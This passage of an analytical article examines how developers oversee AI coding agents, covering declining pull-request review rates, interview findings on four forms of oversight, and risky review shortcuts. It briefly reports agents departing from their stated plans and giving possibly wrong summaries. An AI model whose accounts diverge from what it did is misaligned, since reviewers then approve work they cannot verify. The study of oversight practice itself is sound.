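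The review rate was lowest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", who showed the strongest signs of automation. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of their pull requests, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024. The rate was already low before coding agents were in use, so agents can't be the whole explanation.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Interviews suggested that developers had turned to these tools because the number of pull requests was growing, but the results didn't show that the tools had removed the difficulty of keeping up. An AI summary saves reading time, but it is also another account that the reviewer may not check.

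### What developers do besides approving

Logs record that someone clicked "approve" but not what they had looked at or why. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about this. The developers described four forms of oversight:

- Before giving the agent a task, they limited what it could do, for example by listing things it must never delete.
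- They planned the work with the agent, broke it into small parts and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves.
- They occasionally watched the agent work and stopped it if it seemed lost.
- Afterwards, they reviewed the code, ran tests and asked for corrections.

Developers negotiated plans with the agent. One would ask it whether part of a plan was right, or why the plan needed two classes (building blocks of a program). This may explain some of the 39 per cent of plans that people refuse, since rejecting a draft is an ordinary way to get a better one. Through this negotiation, these developers often learned much more about a plan than someone who first sees it when asked to approve it.

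The developers interviewed rarely monitored the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They noticed trouble mostly through rough signs, such as a task taking unusually long. This weakens Anthropic's description of experienced users as active monitors but doesn't refute it. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and these developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they lost little by waiting for the result.

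Intervening wasn't easy either. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. An airline crew can't start again, and being able to do so makes recovering from a coding mistake much less dangerous. But restarting doesn't restore the understanding that people lose when they don't write the code. Another developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size because the agent had written all the code.

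#### Shortcuts in reviewing finished work

Some developers reviewing finished work treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. "I just look at the plan," one said. This is risky because coding agents often departed from their plans in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, though it saves a lot of reading and careful planning makes it feel safe.

Others relied on passing tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box. This works only if the tests cover everything people care about, including side effects nobody asked for. The approach is especially weak when the agent writes both the tests and the code, because it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

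Developers also skimmed the agent's summaries, explanations and changes for anything odd. One developer checked that the agent's work matched its stated reasoning, and another asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Both methods can reveal a missing part, but they are less useful if the agent's account is wrong, because the reviewer is partly comparing the agent's output with more of its own output.

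Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That would satisfy almost any rule about careful review, but a reviewer can't recognise a mistake without the relevant knowledge. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but both agents may misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

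The developers relied on these shortcuts more for some projects than for others. Some gave agents almost complete freedom on prototypes. One who worked on larger systems read and approved every line, because colleagues needed someone who knew exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more information than anyone could review fully. That seems right for low-stakes work, but the danger is that a person can keep using a shortcut after the stakes rise, since it feels the same and usually gives the same answer.

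Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers, and all had experience with agents. People who know less about programming would probably find review harder. The interviews also can't show how many errors each shortcut let through, because developers can't report mistakes they never noticed.
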